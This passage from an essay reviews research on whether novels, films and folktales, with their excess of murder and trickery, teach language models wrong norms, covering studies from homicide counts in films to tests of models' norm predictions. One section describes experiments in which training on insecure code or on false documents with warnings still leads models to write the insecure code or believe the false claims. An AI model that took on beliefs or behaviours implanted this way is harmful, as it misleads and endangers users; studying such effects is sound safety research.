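The figure for firearms differs from the one in the thesis, where Gent compares the real 70 percent with 27 percent in films. That 27 percent is the share of fatal shootings among all violent incidents, including those in which nobody died. Guns accounted for 48 percent of the killings, and for 63 percent of those in which the synopsis makes the weapon clear. So the films portray the sex of killers almost accurately, but victims and weapons less accurately.

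Someone could therefore learn from these films that most killers are men, which is true, while forming a very wrong idea of how often people kill. In statistical terms, fiction can get a conditional probability right and the base rate wrong. This distinction weakens the claim that fiction misleads about wrongdoing in general. But the films' agreement with reality may be partly a result of the selection, because Gent excluded horror, war films, fantasy and science fiction to study realistic violence. Fiction can also get conditional probabilities wrong, such as the share of deaths that are homicides.

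The match may not last, either. KEYT reports on a study of film dialogue in which female characters used fewer murderous verbs than male characters, but used more of them over time. In the real homicide statistics that Gent cites, the balance between male and female offenders stayed roughly constant for decades. However, the study's verb counts don't measure how many women in films commit murder, since a woman who uses these verbs may be a detective as easily as a killer.

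Researchers have yet to compare how often theft, fraud, adultery, bullying and ordinary quarrels occur in fiction and in real life. The case of Mara and the wallet illustrates this gap. Cohn and colleagues measured how often staff at institutions around the world reported lost wallets, but nobody seems to have counted how often fictional characters return the wallets they find.

### Why stories contain so much killing

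Morin and colleagues tested the idea that people enjoy stories because stories let them rehearse emergencies. They call these emergencies ordeals, meaning threats that are rare, severe and possible to survive by reacting well once they have begun. A murderous attack is an ordeal because fighting or running may save the victim, while an infection mostly isn't, because quick thinking comes too late once someone is ill. Nobody can safely practise being attacked, so a taste for imagined attacks might have helped our ancestors survive.

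The deaths in novels fit this theory quite well. Murder is the most exaggerated cause in the table, and natural death is the least. Animal attacks now cause almost no deaths in the United States, but they account for 1.7 percent of deaths in the novels. In Pat Conroy's family romance *The Prince of Tides*, a pet tiger attacks intruders in a suburban house. But the theory also predicts more violent death in fiction than in private writing, and the second study found no such difference.

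Another weakness of the theory as an account of training is that readers can't act on what they read and find out whether it would have worked. Conversation, games and pretend play all give that kind of feedback. Morin and colleagues make the same objection to the claim that fiction trains people to understand others.

A rival theory, from the psychologist Daniel Nettle, is that fiction is exaggerated gossip. People pay attention to news of murders and marriages because such events change whom they can trust and who is allied with whom. Invented people can't affect a reader's life in this way, so novelists need more extreme events to hold attention. A character may have to poison his wife to be as interesting as a neighbour having an affair. This theory explains the excess of murder as well as the first does, but both predict more killing in fiction than in private writing, so the letters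 and diaries are a problem for both.

The letters and diaries fit better with a general preference for bad news and for news about people, which would affect all writing. Ignoring a real threat can do far more harm than worrying about a false one, so it makes sense for people to take an interest in reports of danger. That explains why someone would read a letter about a killer in the area, but not why the same person would enjoy a murder mystery, knowing that the killer doesn't exist.

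Plot probably explains part of that. A story needs a problem and an ending, and crime supplies both. In McClure's counts, words for murder, criminal justice, forgiveness, joy and marriage all cluster towards the ends of novels. Stories may therefore overrepresent reconciliations and weddings as well as killings, since all three make good endings. If so, fiction exaggerates how often life-changing events happen, both good and bad, and a count of wrongdoing alone would miss the good ones.

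Curation would have different effects depending on which explanation is right. If invented stories are unusually violent because their writers have to make up for the lack of real consequences, replacing novels with true stories should reduce the number of killings in a corpus. If they are violent because violence helps a plot, memoirs and true-crime books would have much the same problem, because their authors also choose events that make a good story. If people prefer to read and write about danger, even a corpus of private letters would contain far more violent death than its writers' lives did.

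## Showing wrongdoing and approving of it

A story signals how to regard an act through who does it, what follows from it, and how the narrator and the other characters judge it, as well as through how often it occurs. These signals can conflict. The simplest version of the third premise relies only on frequency: novels contain far more murder than life does, so a model trained on them will treat murder as normal. *Folktales as indigenous pedagogic tools for educating school children* quotes a parent in Cameroon who tells a story about a tortoise that lies to the king every day to win favours and ends up in the palace prison. The tortoise lies many times and is punished only once, but the parent tells the story to teach that lying is wrong.

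The stories that researchers have studied mostly show disapproval of wrongdoing through their characters, consequences and judgments, though there are important exceptions. Researchers have much less evidence that audiences learn from these signals.

### Heroes and villains

Carroll, Johnson and colleagues (2012), in *Graphing Jane Austen*, reported an online survey about characters in British novels from Austen to Forster. About 519 scholars and students of Victorian literature filled in 1,470 questionnaires on 435 characters. They rated each character's motives and personality, rated their own feelings about the character, and classified the character as a protagonist, an antagonist or an associate of either. The table gives average scores in standard deviations from the average for all characters.

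| | Male protagonists | Female protagonists | Male antagonists | Female antagonists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeks wealth, power and prestige | −0.03 | −0.26 | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| Seeks to learn, create, make friends and help others | 0.59 | 0.41 | −0.64 | −0.50 |
| Agreeableness | 0.25 | 0.52 | −1.13 | −1.19 |
| Reader's dislike | −0.37 | −0.47 | 1.38 | 1.21 |
| Reader's interest | −0.15 | 0.36 | 0.12 | 0.25 |

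Readers of these novels dislike most of the characters who try to dominate others. A model trained on these novels may well learn to associate domination with villains, even if many of the characters are domineering.

The survey has some weaknesses as evidence. The same person both chose a character's role and rated that character, so a reader who despised a character might have marked them down on everything. Readers agreed almost unanimously about famous heroines (80 of 81 called Elizabeth Bennet a protagonist), but characters outside Austen's novels had fewer than three raters each on average. The questions also covered motives rather than acts, so the survey can't show which characters do most of the lying or stealing.

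Male protagonists interested readers less than the antagonists did. Carroll and colleagues suggest that these mild, conscientious men lack power and therefore charisma. People may therefore pay more attention to a villain, but a language model in pretraining has to predict the hero's words too.

In *Portrayal of Personality in Victorian Novels*, Johnson, Carroll and colleagues (2011) used the same survey to argue that Victorian authors portray personality fairly accurately but exaggerate the importance of agreeableness. They suggest that this encourages readers to cooperate, though the survey didn't measure that effect. If they are right about the novels, fiction exaggerates the importance of kindness as well as the frequency of murder.

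A novel can also endorse something that none of its characters argue for. Virtually all of Austen's characters, good and bad, want high rank and material comfort, though the villains want only these things or want them most. Carroll and colleagues conclude that Austen condemns individuals who try to dominate others but tacitly accepts the dominance of their class. A model could easily learn from such novels that seeking rank is normal, because both heroes and villains do it.

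### What happens to wrongdoers

Tales about tricksters, such as the lying tortoise, are useful for studying consequences because they all involve a deception but end differently. *Folklore* (2021), by the economists Michalopoulos and Xue, uses a catalogue of oral traditions compiled by Yuri Berezkin. According to LSE's *Folklore a window into the past* (2021), the catalogue covers 958 societies and 2,564 motifs, which are images or episodes that recur across tales. Communities with tales in which the trickster is more often punished are more trusting and more prosperous today. Consequences seem to matter in other kinds of tale too, since people who grew up with stories in which challenges tend to end badly are more risk-averse and less likely to start businesses.

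These patterns also hold among second-generation immigrants, so present-day conditions in the ancestral country can't fully explain them. But children inherit many things from their parents besides stories, and a community that already dislikes cheats may prefer tales in which cheats suffer. Michalopoulos and Xue themselves use the punished tricksters to measure how little a community tolerates antisocial behaviour.

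A language model could learn what the tellers approve of from how the tales end, whether the tales shaped the norms or the norms shaped the tales. Counting the deceptions in the tales would miss this information.

Modern fiction often punishes wrongdoers as well. If audiences learn from such endings, people who watch a lot of fiction should believe more strongly that the world is just. Appel (2008), in *Fictional Narratives Cultivate Just-World Beliefs*, found this in surveys of 128 people in Germany and 387 in Austria. People who watched more television overall, however, tended to see the world as meaner and more frightening. OnFiction (2008), a blog on the psychology of fiction, suggests that this is largely because the news shows victims of violence and disaster whose suffering has no satisfying ending.

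A later survey cast doubt on this explanation. Bilandzic, Schnell and Sukalla (2019), in *The Cultivation of Idealistic Moral Expectations*, reasoned that crime drama should have the strongest effect, because its plots typically end with the criminal being punished. But among 520 German adults, those who watched more crime drama were no more likely to believe in a just world. Those who watched more television overall were very slightly more likely to, though this result was only marginally significant. Perhaps viewers don't find crime drama especially just. In a separate test, 291 people rated how typical a just world was of the genre, and the average was 4.4 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 4.1 for television in general.

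*Fiction increases trust in Democracy* (2024) reports that, among 130 students in Salamanca, fiction that showed the security services effectively fighting crime influenced belief in a just world, which in turn influenced how well students thought the real services performed. An indirect effect in such a small sample is weak evidence, so it remains uncertain how much people learn from the punishments in fiction.

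Many thefts go unpunished, so a model that learned about consequences from detective stories would overestimate how often thieves get caught. That error might discourage theft, but it could also do harm. As OnFiction notes, people who believe in a just world look for explanations when events seem unjust, and one explanation is that the victim deserved it.

### Stories that reward wrongdoing

Some stories reward wrongdoing, and text adventure games make the rewards easy to count because they keep score. In these games, the player types commands and reads what happens next. *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues, 2021) examines 25 games by Infocom, a leading publisher of interactive fiction in the 1980s. A team of students spent six months reading more than 400,000 lines of source code and labelling every morally significant event. They graded wrongs by severity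 from 1 to 3, with murder at 3, theft at 2 and attempted theft at 1.

The researchers then followed expert walkthroughs, which are instructions for getting the maximum score, and found that 17.2 percent of the actions that earned points were immoral. The experts avoided most unnecessary wrongdoing, so players probably could not have earned all of those points without acting immorally. One game rewards the player for killing a lizard gruesomely, and another gives no points for helping an old man.

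However, the figure depends on a broad definition of immorality. Hendrycks and colleagues labelled an action immoral if it was bad in some respect, even if something else could outweigh the harm. Stealing a key to escape from a kidnapper would presumably count. The labels are also disputable. *Aligning to Social Norms and Values in Interactive Narratives* (2022) reports that trained crowd workers who judged 210 moments from the games agreed with the good or bad label only 67 percent of the time.

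A designer who awards points for a theft may be rewarding the player only for solving a puzzle, without approving of stealing. But someone who learned only from transcripts of these games would see thefts followed by rewards, often with no comment on whether stealing was wrong.

The economist Robin Hanson argues in *Why We Fight Over Fiction* that even morally ambiguous stories usually leave their audience able to judge what happens. Viewers of *The Sopranos* may sympathize with gangsters, and the gangsters may win, but viewers still know that murder is wrong. Hanson believes that audiences dislike stories in which they can't tell whether an important act is right, so writers avoid them. He thinks this is why few stories are set inside large firms or government agencies unless the wrongdoing is obvious, such as a company causing cancer with its pollution. The essay offers examples rather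 than data. If Hanson is right, fiction teaches language models least about the dilemmas of modern organizations, where many AI assistants work.

### A murderer, a narrator and a thief

Raskolnikov in *Crime and Punishment* kills two women with an axe and keeps much of the reader's sympathy. Dostoevsky makes him suffer fever and dread, confess, and serve a sentence in Siberia, which leaves little doubt that the murders were wrong. Many scenes before the confession depend on his fear of discovery. A model that had learned to treat murder as ordinary would predict these scenes badly, because it would assign too low a probability to a murderer being afraid.

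*Dexter*, a television series about a police employee who secretly kills murderers, is more troublesome. Its hero often goes unpunished, and viewers are meant to see some justice in what he does. Bilandzic and colleagues cite research suggesting that viewers find a vigilante's logic hard to resist. But the story presents these killings as acceptable only because the victims are guilty and the law has failed. Someone who took a norm from it would more likely learn that private revenge is sometimes acceptable than that murder is normal, and this narrower lesson might be worse because it comes with a justification.

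In *Lolita*, the narrator and protagonist, Humbert Humbert, describes his abuse of a child as a love story. Most of the explicit judgments in the book are his, and a reader who relied on them would reach the wrong conclusion. Readers have to infer Nabokov's judgment from details Humbert mentions in passing, such as the girl's sobbing every night once she thinks he is asleep. A model trained on the novel gets much more practice at producing Humbert's excuses than at producing replies to them. Its training data probably also includes reviews and study guides that condemn him outright, and these may teach that judgment better than the novel does.

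The strongest support for the simple version of the premise comes from books whose readers enjoy watching a trickster succeed. Arsène Lupin, Maurice Leblanc's gentleman burglar, robs people constantly, usually gets away with it, and does it so stylishly that the narrator and even some of his opponents admire him. All four signals favour the thief. The study of Cameroonian folktales includes a much older kind of example, in which a rice farmer puts an animal's intestines on his stomach and plays dead to catch the birds that have been eating his crop. The parent telling the story draws the moral that the farmer was wise.

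Even in these stories, the victims seem to deserve what happens to them. The birds were destroying the farmer's rice, and one of Lupin's best-known victims is a baron who made his fortune suspiciously fast. A model might therefore learn that deception is admirable when the victim deserves it, as many people believe. Nobody seems to have counted how often swindlers win in novels, or how often their victims are innocent.

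### How a model could learn the judgment

In pretraining, a model learns to predict every word of a story. Suppose a character named Mara finds a wallet on a night bus, and the story reads: "Mara pocketed the notes. It was a shabby thing to do, and she knew it." Training on this passage makes "pocketed" more probable after a character finds a wallet, and "shabby" more probable after a character keeps the money. If the story goes on to describe the driver's contempt, Mara's excuses to her sister and a policeman's questions, the model learns to predict those too. To predict these words well, it needs some representation of the norm that Mara has broken. Training on a story about wrongdoing therefore also teaches the model to predict how people judge it, at least when the judgment is in the text.

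But a model that learns to judge wrongdoing won't necessarily produce less of it. In *Learning from Negative Examples*, Enkhbayar (2025) tested this with insecure code. Enkhbayar further trained copies of a small language model on insecure code presented as correct, on the same kind of code marked with warnings such as "DO NOT USE", or on other material, then asked each copy to write new programs in which such flaws could plausibly appear.

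| Further training | Outputs containing the insecure code |
|---|---|
| None | 16.7% |
| Insecure code presented as correct | 83.3% |
| Insecure code with warnings | 76.7% |
| Descriptions of the flaws, without code | 33.3% |
| Indirect references, such as news reports and fiction about hacking | 23.3% |
| Secure code only | 10.0% |

Warnings in the training data made no significant difference to how often the model wrote insecure code. But all the outputs from the model trained on warnings also included the warning, so it had learned the disapproval as well as the behavior.

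The experiment is a loose analogy for fiction. The model had only about three billion parameters, and Enkhbayar studied only code. The model also produces a program directly, whereas a story describes an act that someone else performs. Indirect references, the condition closest to fiction, raised the rate by less than seven percentage points, a difference of two programs if each condition had 30 outputs, as the percentages suggest.

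*Believe It or Not* (2025) found something similar with false facts. Models trained on documents with disclaimers still came to believe the false claims in them, and the disclaimers weakened that belief only when the claims were egregious. Yet when asked directly whether the documents were trustworthy, the models easily recognized them as false. So a model can understand a label when it reads one and still not apply it to what it learns in training.

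In these experiments, the warning or disclaimer was explicit and close to the text it referred to. In novels, the judgment is often less explicit or further from the deed. Bilandzic and colleagues note that a television story may leave a wrong unpunished until the end, and many novels do the same. A plausible hypothesis is that models learn a judgment less well when it comes 300 pages after the deed. Three hundred pages are about 90,000 words, or more than 100,000 tokens, and developers typically do most of their pretraining on much shorter stretches of text. A theft and the arrest that follows it would then fall in separate training examples, and the model would have to predict the arrest without the theft in its context.

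There is only indirect evidence for this hypothesis. *Where is the answer?* (2024) trained models on factual documents and then asked questions about them, none of which concerned stories or morals. With the most successful training method in one comparison, a model gave the exact answer to 60 percent of questions when the answer had appeared at the start of a document. The score fell to 27 percent at the second of six positions and changed little after that, reaching 21 percent at the end. This suggests that models learn openings unusually well, but it doesn't show that learning keeps getting worse further into a document.

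Models may also learn less from a judgment that is only implied. *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026), a survey, notes that readers usually have to infer a story's moral. One method it describes has a model summarize the story, identify the protagonist and antagonist, and work out the central topic before proposing a moral. Models can infer morals fairly well. *Lessons Without Borders?* (2026) cites studies in which they produced plausible ones for stories in English and Chinese. But those models were given a story and told to interpret it, while a model in pretraining only has to predict the next word.

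Researchers could test both hypotheses by training copies of a model on the same stories with the judgment in different places. In one set, the narrator would condemn the theft in the sentence after it. In another, the condemnation would come in the final chapter. In a third, the reader would have to infer it from how the other characters behave. There seems to be no published experiment of this kind.

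## What models measurably learn from novels and stories

Adding novels to a small model's training text makes it much better at predicting how characters talk to and deal with one another. Training an assistant further on old bestsellers changes whom it describes as a chief executive or a vandal. Current assistants predict what Americans consider appropriate more accurately than almost any individual American does. But these results don't show that a model learned norms of conduct from the novels in its pretraining text, because nobody seems to have varied those novels and then tested the model's norms.

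### Teaching norms with labelled stories

Researchers proposed using stories to teach machines norms well before today's chatbots existed. In 2016, Mark Riedl and Brent Harrison of Georgia Tech presented a system called Quixote. They argued that there is no manual for being human, and that a culture's stories may be the best substitute. Their paper, *Using Stories to Teach Human Values to Artificial Agents*, gives the example of a robot that has to pick up a prescription as quickly as possible. The fastest way is to rob the pharmacy, but Quixote rewards the robot for acting like the protagonist of a story, who waits in line and pays.

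Quixote built on an earlier program, Scheherazade, which collected plots from people online and combined them into a map of the usual steps. Quixote turned the map into rewards and punishments for a machine that learned by trial and error. Because the researchers gathered these plots for the purpose, they avoided fiction's overrepresentation of events such as robbery. Someone asked to describe a trip to the pharmacy has no reason to include a robbery, but a crime novelist might. Rewarding a machine for resembling the protagonist would also work badly when the protagonist is a thief, as in the Arsène Lupin stories.

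In *Learning Norms from Stories* (2019), Frazier, Al Nahian and colleagues used a published comic strip instead. *Goofus & Gallant* has appeared in the American children's magazine *Highlights* since the 1940s. Gallant always behaves properly and Goofus never does, so each boy's name labels his behaviour as good or bad. The team took 1,387 sentences from strips published between 1995 and 2017, replaced the names with pronouns, and trained several models on half of the sentences to tell which boy each one described. BERT, a 2018 model that fills in missing words, got 90.8 percent of the other half right, compared with 82 percent for twenty people who tried the same task.

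Before this training, BERT scored 61.4 percent. That score is a poor measure of the norms it had learned from its pretraining text, because it had not yet been trained to sort sentences into two groups. A better comparison is a network trained only on the strip, which scored 75.4 percent. Much of BERT's advantage over that network after training may have come from the novels and Wikipedia articles in its pretraining text, although the two networks also differ in design.

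Frazier and colleagues then tested whether what the models learned carried over to other stories. They used plot ideas from *Plotto*, a 1920s handbook for writers, and sentences from fans' summaries of science fiction. The table's figures for always giving the more common label are calculated from the team's reported precision and recall.

| Test sentences | Always giving the commoner label | BERT trained on the strip | BERT after further training on the new stories |
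|---|---|---|---|
| *Goofus & Gallant* | about 51% | 90.8% | – |
| *Plotto* | about 74% | 74.1% | 83.8% |
| Science fiction summaries | about 63% | 65.0% | 87.4% |

BERT learned rather little from the strip alone that it could apply to other texts. It separated the two kinds of behaviour better than chance, but on *Plotto* it was no more accurate than a program that gave every sentence the same label. Another model, XLNet, did better on science fiction (73.1 percent) but much worse on *Plotto* (54.3 percent).

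The new labels may be part of the problem. The researchers told the crowd workers who supplied them to consider whether the behaviour would be surprising in context. That is closer to a descriptive norm, whereas the strip teaches injunctive ones. For example, a thriller character who forges a signature may be behaving badly but not surprisingly.

The norms in this experiment also came from the labels as much as from the stories. Frazier and colleagues point out that swapping the labels could produce a model with the opposite values from the same sentences. Ordinary novels have no such labels, so the experiment shows that a model can learn norms from labeled stories, but not that models learn norms from fiction in pretraining. Developers no longer need a comic strip for this purpose, since current assistants can judge such scenes when asked, but it is much harder to find out what they learned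 this from.

### Two models, one with novels

Roland and So came closest to isolating the effect of novels in pretraining. They trained two copies of BERT from scratch on two billion words each. The Wiki Model learned only from Wikipedia, while the Full Model learned from 1.5 billion words of Wikipedia and 500 million words of novels from Smashwords, roughly the proportions in the original BERT. Because the amount of text was the same, the Full Model's advantages can't be due to more training. They then hid words, one at a time, in articles and novels that neither model had trained on, and counted how often each model's first guess was right.

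| | Hidden words in Wikipedia | Hidden words in novels |
|---|---|---|
| Wiki Model | 65% | 54% |
| Full Model | 63% | 66% |

Replacing a quarter of the encyclopedia with novels cost two percentage points on Wikipedia and gained twelve on fiction. Accuracy counts only first guesses, so Roland and So also measured how much probability each model gave to the correct word. The standard measure is the loss, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability of the hidden word. On novels the loss was 2.38 for the Wiki Model and 1.66 for the Full Model. Converting these back into typical probabilities (strictly, geometric averages) gives:

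Wiki Model: e^(−2.38) ≈ 0.09
Full Model: e^(−1.66) ≈ 0.19

The Full Model typically gave the right word about twice the probability. Roland and So report a gain of 1.03 bits per word, where one bit corresponds to a doubling of probability.

It is hardly surprising that training on novels helps a model predict novels. The more interesting result comes from the Wikipedia test, where the Full Model was worse overall but consistently better on a couple of dozen words. Most of them concern people and what they say, think or might do:

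- pronouns, such as "you", "she", "herself" and "them"
- words common in conversation, such as "say", "asks", "what" and "how"
- "know" and "want"
- "could", "would" and the first part of "wouldn't"
- "something", "anything" and "nothing"
- "eyes"

A few others, including "scorer" and the euro sign, have no obvious connection with novels. By contrast, the names "Michelle" and "Ronnie" were among the five words on which novels hurt the model most, perhaps because a name in Wikipedia usually belongs to a particular real person. Roland and So conclude that the model learned from fiction to keep track of a person through a text. To predict "her" correctly, a model must keep some record of who has been mentioned and what she has been doing.

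This gives limited support to the argument that fiction is good social training. "Know" and "want" are basic vocabulary for theory of mind, and a model that predicts them better has learned something about when people write about beliefs and desires. But it may have learned only the phrasing, since neither model was tested on working out what somebody falsely believed.

The models also produced different kinds of text. In a sample of fifty generated sentences, about half of the Wiki Model's read like articles on government or natural history, including one about a bird that builds a dummy nest. The rest resembled database entries for chart positions and hockey results. About half of the Full Model's sentences contained dialogue, and another quarter described a character's thoughts or actions. In one, the speaker blames somebody "for dating people and killing the culprits". Fifty sentences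 are enough to show such a large difference in style, but far too few to estimate how often each model's characters kill or lie.

To find what the novels had contributed most, Roland and So ranked passages from the unseen novels by how much better the Full Model predicted them, and read the top passage from each of fifty authors. All fifty passages had more than one character, and nearly all had at least one man and one woman. Most came from a turning point or a climax, such as a fight, a sex scene, a first meeting or the discovery of a clue. In one passage, from Christina Tetreault's romance *The Courage to Love*, Mia is in hospital after a car crash and tells Sean to go and rest. He clenches his jaw, "a telltale sign he wanted to argue". The passage depends on reading a person's intentions from his face, which is close to the skill the eyes test measures in people.

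The model gained most on scenes of conflict or its relief, which advocates of curation might see as a warning, but Roland and So give no figures for randomly chosen passages from the same books. Those passages might look similar, since most pages of a romance probably have a man and a woman on them and popular novelists try to put some tension on every page. The ranking also measures how predictable the passages became, and stock scenes are easier to learn than original ones.

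The experiment barely tests the third premise of the case for curation, that models take norms from what stories depict. Nobody asked either model how people behave or should behave. The Full Model might be more or less likely than the Wiki Model to expect Mara to keep the money in the wallet, or neither might have a stable expectation. BERT is also small and old by current standards, and its two billion words of training data are a tiny fraction of what a current model trains on. Pronouns and dialogue are common across the web, so novels would probably add less to a model trained on a broad sample of it. And because the alternative to novels was an encyclopedia, the experiment can't show whether the gains came from fiction. Memoirs, interviews or Reddit threads might have improved results on the same words.

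### Bestsellers by decade

Another approach is to vary which novels a model learns from. In *Fine-Tuned LLMs are “Time Capsules” for Tracking Societal Bias Through Books*, Madhusudan, Morabito and colleagues (2025) collected 593 popular novels, mostly from the bestseller lists of *Publishers Weekly*, and sorted them by decade from the 1950s to the 2010s. They then trained a separate copy of each of three assistants (Llama 3 70B, Mixtral 8x7B and Gemini 1.0 Pro) on each decade's novels.

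To check that the copies had learned from the novels, the researchers compared the names in their output with the names in the books. For the copy of Llama 3 trained on 1950s novels, the overlap rose from 0.4 percent to 23 percent. They then gave every copy unfinished sentences, such as "The CEO of the company I am interviewing for is...", and collected 50 completions of each. GPT-4 sorted the completions by the gender, race, religion or sexual orientation of the person described. In a test on 50 completions, its sorting matched human judgment on 46.

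The table gives some of the Llama 3 results as shares of the 50 completions. The rows don't cover every answer, because many completions didn't specify the group.

| Novels from the | Chief executive is a woman | Chief executive is a man | A woman's fiancé prompt gives a same-sex couple | Mathematician is Black | Person defacing a monument is Muslim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950s | 8% | 60% | 2% | 28% | 22% |
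| 1960s | 4% | 50% | 0% | 26% | 34% |
| 1970s | 8% | 62% | 0% | 28% | 18% |
| 1980s | 4% | 62% | 0% | 22% | 36% |
| 1990s | 12% | 36% | 6% | 28% | 26% |
| 2000s | 12% | 36% | 10% | 14% | 38% |
| 2010s | 22% | 42% | 12% | 6% | 48% |

Madhusudan and colleagues connect these trends with history. For example, they link the rise in women executives to the feminism of the 1990s, and the rise in Muslim vandals in the 2000s to the attacks of September 11. The trends for women executives and same-sex couples run in the expected direction. But with only 50 completions, the rise in women executives from 8 to 22 percent means eleven women instead of four, which is at the edge of what chance could produce. The explanation for the Muslim vandals is weaker, because the figure was already 36 percent for novels from the 1980s.

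The oddest result is that Llama 3, after training on novels from the 1950s, made the mathematician Black in 28 percent of completions and white in 20 percent. Madhusudan and colleagues read the later decline as a sign that contemporary literature underrepresents Black people in science. But the bestsellers of the 1950s are unlikely to have featured many Black mathematicians, so the figure more likely reflects something in the original assistant, or in how the prompt works, that the novels changed only indirectly.

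Some roles didn't occur in the books. For example, the team found no use of "CEO" in the novels from the 1950s when it tried an older method that measures which words appear near each other, yet the models trained on those novels still mostly made the chief executive a man. They may have generalized from the bosses and husbands in the books. If so, a model could also apply norms it learned from novels to situations that no novelist described. Or the stereotype may have been left over from pretraining.

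After training, the three assistants' answers were similar when averaged across decades. Between 69 and 73 percent of their nurses were women, and between 47 and 53 percent of their chief executives were men. Madhusudan and colleagues take this as evidence that the stereotypes come from the books. They also found that training on the books had changed the assistants in different directions, for example increasing references to Islam in Gemini's answers and reducing them in Llama's, as one would expect if the books were making their answers more alike. But all three had learned from much the same internet text, which also often portrays nurses as women, so the similarity may not come from the books. An obvious control would be to train copies of the assistants on nonfiction from the same decades, which the team leaves to future work.

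The study is good evidence that concentrated training on novels can change what a large model writes about social groups. The changes were in descriptive expectations about who does what. None of the prompts asked whether an act was right, and the chief executives, nurses and mathematicians weren't doing anything a norm would forbid. As in *Story Imprinting*, the training came last and in concentrated form, so the same books would probably have had far less influence in pretraining.

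### Moral associations in books, news and scripture

Approval is what the Moral Choice Machine tries to measure. Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2020), in *The Moral Choice Machine*, started from a sentence encoder, a network that turns a sentence into a list of 512 numbers so that sentences with similar meanings get similar numbers. They gave it questions such as "Should I kill people?" and compared the question with a positive and a negative answer:

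score = cos(yes, question) − cos(no, question)

Here cos is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction. A high score means the question lies closer to "Yes, you should" than to "No, you should not". The researchers averaged the score over ten phrasings, such as "Is it okay to...?" and "Is it good behavior to...?".

They then trained the encoder further on different collections of text, including Reuters news from three periods, old books digitized by the British Library, and a mixture of religious texts and the constitutions of 193 countries. The table shows how four of the resulting encoders ranked some of the roughly 125 actions, with 1 as the most approved.

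| Action | News, 2008–09 | Scripture and constitutions | Books, 1700–1799 | Books, 1800–1899 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Become a good parent | 9 | 31 | 75 | 3 |
| Love my parents | 70 | 35 | 13 | 44 |
| Go to church | 27 | 11 | 73 | 57 |
| Divorce my wife | 125 | 96 | 28 | 123 |
| Steal money | 101 | 110 | 104 | 112 |
| Kill people | 84 | 67 | 98 | 122 |

Some of these results look right. Church scores highest in the religious collection, and theft scores low in every collection. The encoder trained on nineteenth-century books ranked killing people near the bottom, lower than the encoder trained on recent news did, so these results don't suggest that old books teach tolerance of murder.

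But the scores are too unreliable to be strong evidence either way. Killing people ranks near the middle of the list in scripture and constitutions. "Torture my friend" is among the five most approved actions in books from before 1700, and trusting a machine ranks thirteenth in the nineteenth century, when people did not confide in machines. Flattering words also distort the scores. Harming people gets a negative score, but harming "good, nice, friendly, positive, lovely, sweet and funny people" gets a positive one. Schramowski and colleagues found that some actions never occur in some of the collections, and the encoders ranked them anyway.

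The collections also differ in more than genre. The nineteenth-century books contain about 230 million sentences, and the 1987 news contains about 107,000. The researchers did not separate novels from sermons, histories and travel writing, so even a perfect score would show the combined influence of old books, not that of fiction alone. They suggest adding or removing parts of a single collection to see how the scores change, which is the experiment needed to measure fiction's influence.

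A later version of the method works better. In *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases*, Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2021) used simple verbs such as "steal", "lie", "love" and "help" to find a single direction in BERT's internal representations along which actions run from bad to good. They then used this direction to score longer phrases. The scores correlated well with people's judgments in two surveys, although the direction accounted for only about a quarter of the variation among the verbs.

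BERT had therefore learned roughly what people approve of without labelled examples of good and bad behaviour. Novels are a plausible source, but the study did not vary the training text, and Wikipedia also covers murder and theft.

### How well current models predict everyday norms

Newer models predict some social norms very accurately. In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) combined 37 behaviours with 15 situations to make 555 scenarios, such as crying on a bus or laughing at a job interview. They had 555 Americans rate how appropriate some of these were on a scale from 0 to 9, and asked models to estimate the average ratings. GPT-4.5's estimates accounted for 89 percent of the variation in the averages. They were typically off by 0.68 points, less than an individual participant's ratings typically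 differed from the average. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each came closer to the averages than at least 96 percent of the participants.

The comparison was slightly unfair to the humans, because they gave their own opinions while the models predicted the average opinion. Someone may know that others dislike whistling in lifts but personally see nothing wrong with it. Even so, the models can clearly predict what Americans approve of in everyday life.

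The models' mistakes are more useful for tracing the source of that knowledge. The models tended to err in the same direction on the same scenarios, and their errors correlated at 0.29 to 0.60. All four overrated kissing at the movies, scoring it between 6.1 and 7.5, while people scored it 4.6. Strimling and colleagues tentatively suggest that books and films show a lot of romance in cinemas but little of the annoyance it causes other viewers. This suggestion is the most direct link anyone has drawn between fiction and a current model's error about norms.

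This explanation is also a guess about one of 555 scenarios, made after seeing the results. The models overrated the appropriateness of drinking water at a job interview by 1.5 to 2.9 points, and fiction probably doesn't explain that error. Three of the four models underrated reading in church, probably because they interpreted this as reading a paperback rather than a hymn book.

The models do much worse outside the United States. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) compared estimates from four models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with ratings from more than 25,000 people in 90 societies. The models' estimates varied less than half as much between societies as the real ratings. For the average scenario, the correlation between estimated and real differences was only 0.23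 to 0.33. When the researchers named no society, the models' answers were closest, or second closest, to their own answers for the United States.

The models were best at identifying how norms differ between societies for kissing and flirting, and poor at it for talking and reading a newspaper. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people write more openly about cultural differences in behavior they consider vulgar. Novels might be part of that writing, since they contain a lot of flirting and seldom discuss when it is acceptable to read a newspaper. But that writing might also include travel guides, religious advice and forum arguments, which often state the norms outright.

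On average, all four models rated the scenarios as less acceptable than people did, by 0.2 to 0.6 points on a five-point range. This is slight evidence against the fear that stories full of misconduct teach models to regard bad behaviour as normal, since that would probably make them too permissive. However, the scenarios involve everyday manners rather than crimes, and post-training may have made the assistants stricter than their base models.

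None of these results can isolate the effect of fiction, because the models are finished assistants with undisclosed training data, and all of them learned from a mix of novels, advice columns, news and complaints about other people's manners. The scenarios also test injunctive norms, or what is appropriate, so a model could answer all 555 correctly and still greatly overestimate how often people steal.

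### Whether models overestimate rare events

Fiction would be most likely to distort that kind of estimate, and researchers have tested models for a related error. People write about murder more often than breathing, so a model that copied the frequencies in its training text would rate murder as more common. Shwartz and Choi (2020), in *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?*, found that the models of the time partly overcame this reporting bias. They estimated the plausibility of common but seldom mentioned actions better than raw word counts did, but they overestimated very rare actions and so exaggerated a bias already present in their training text.

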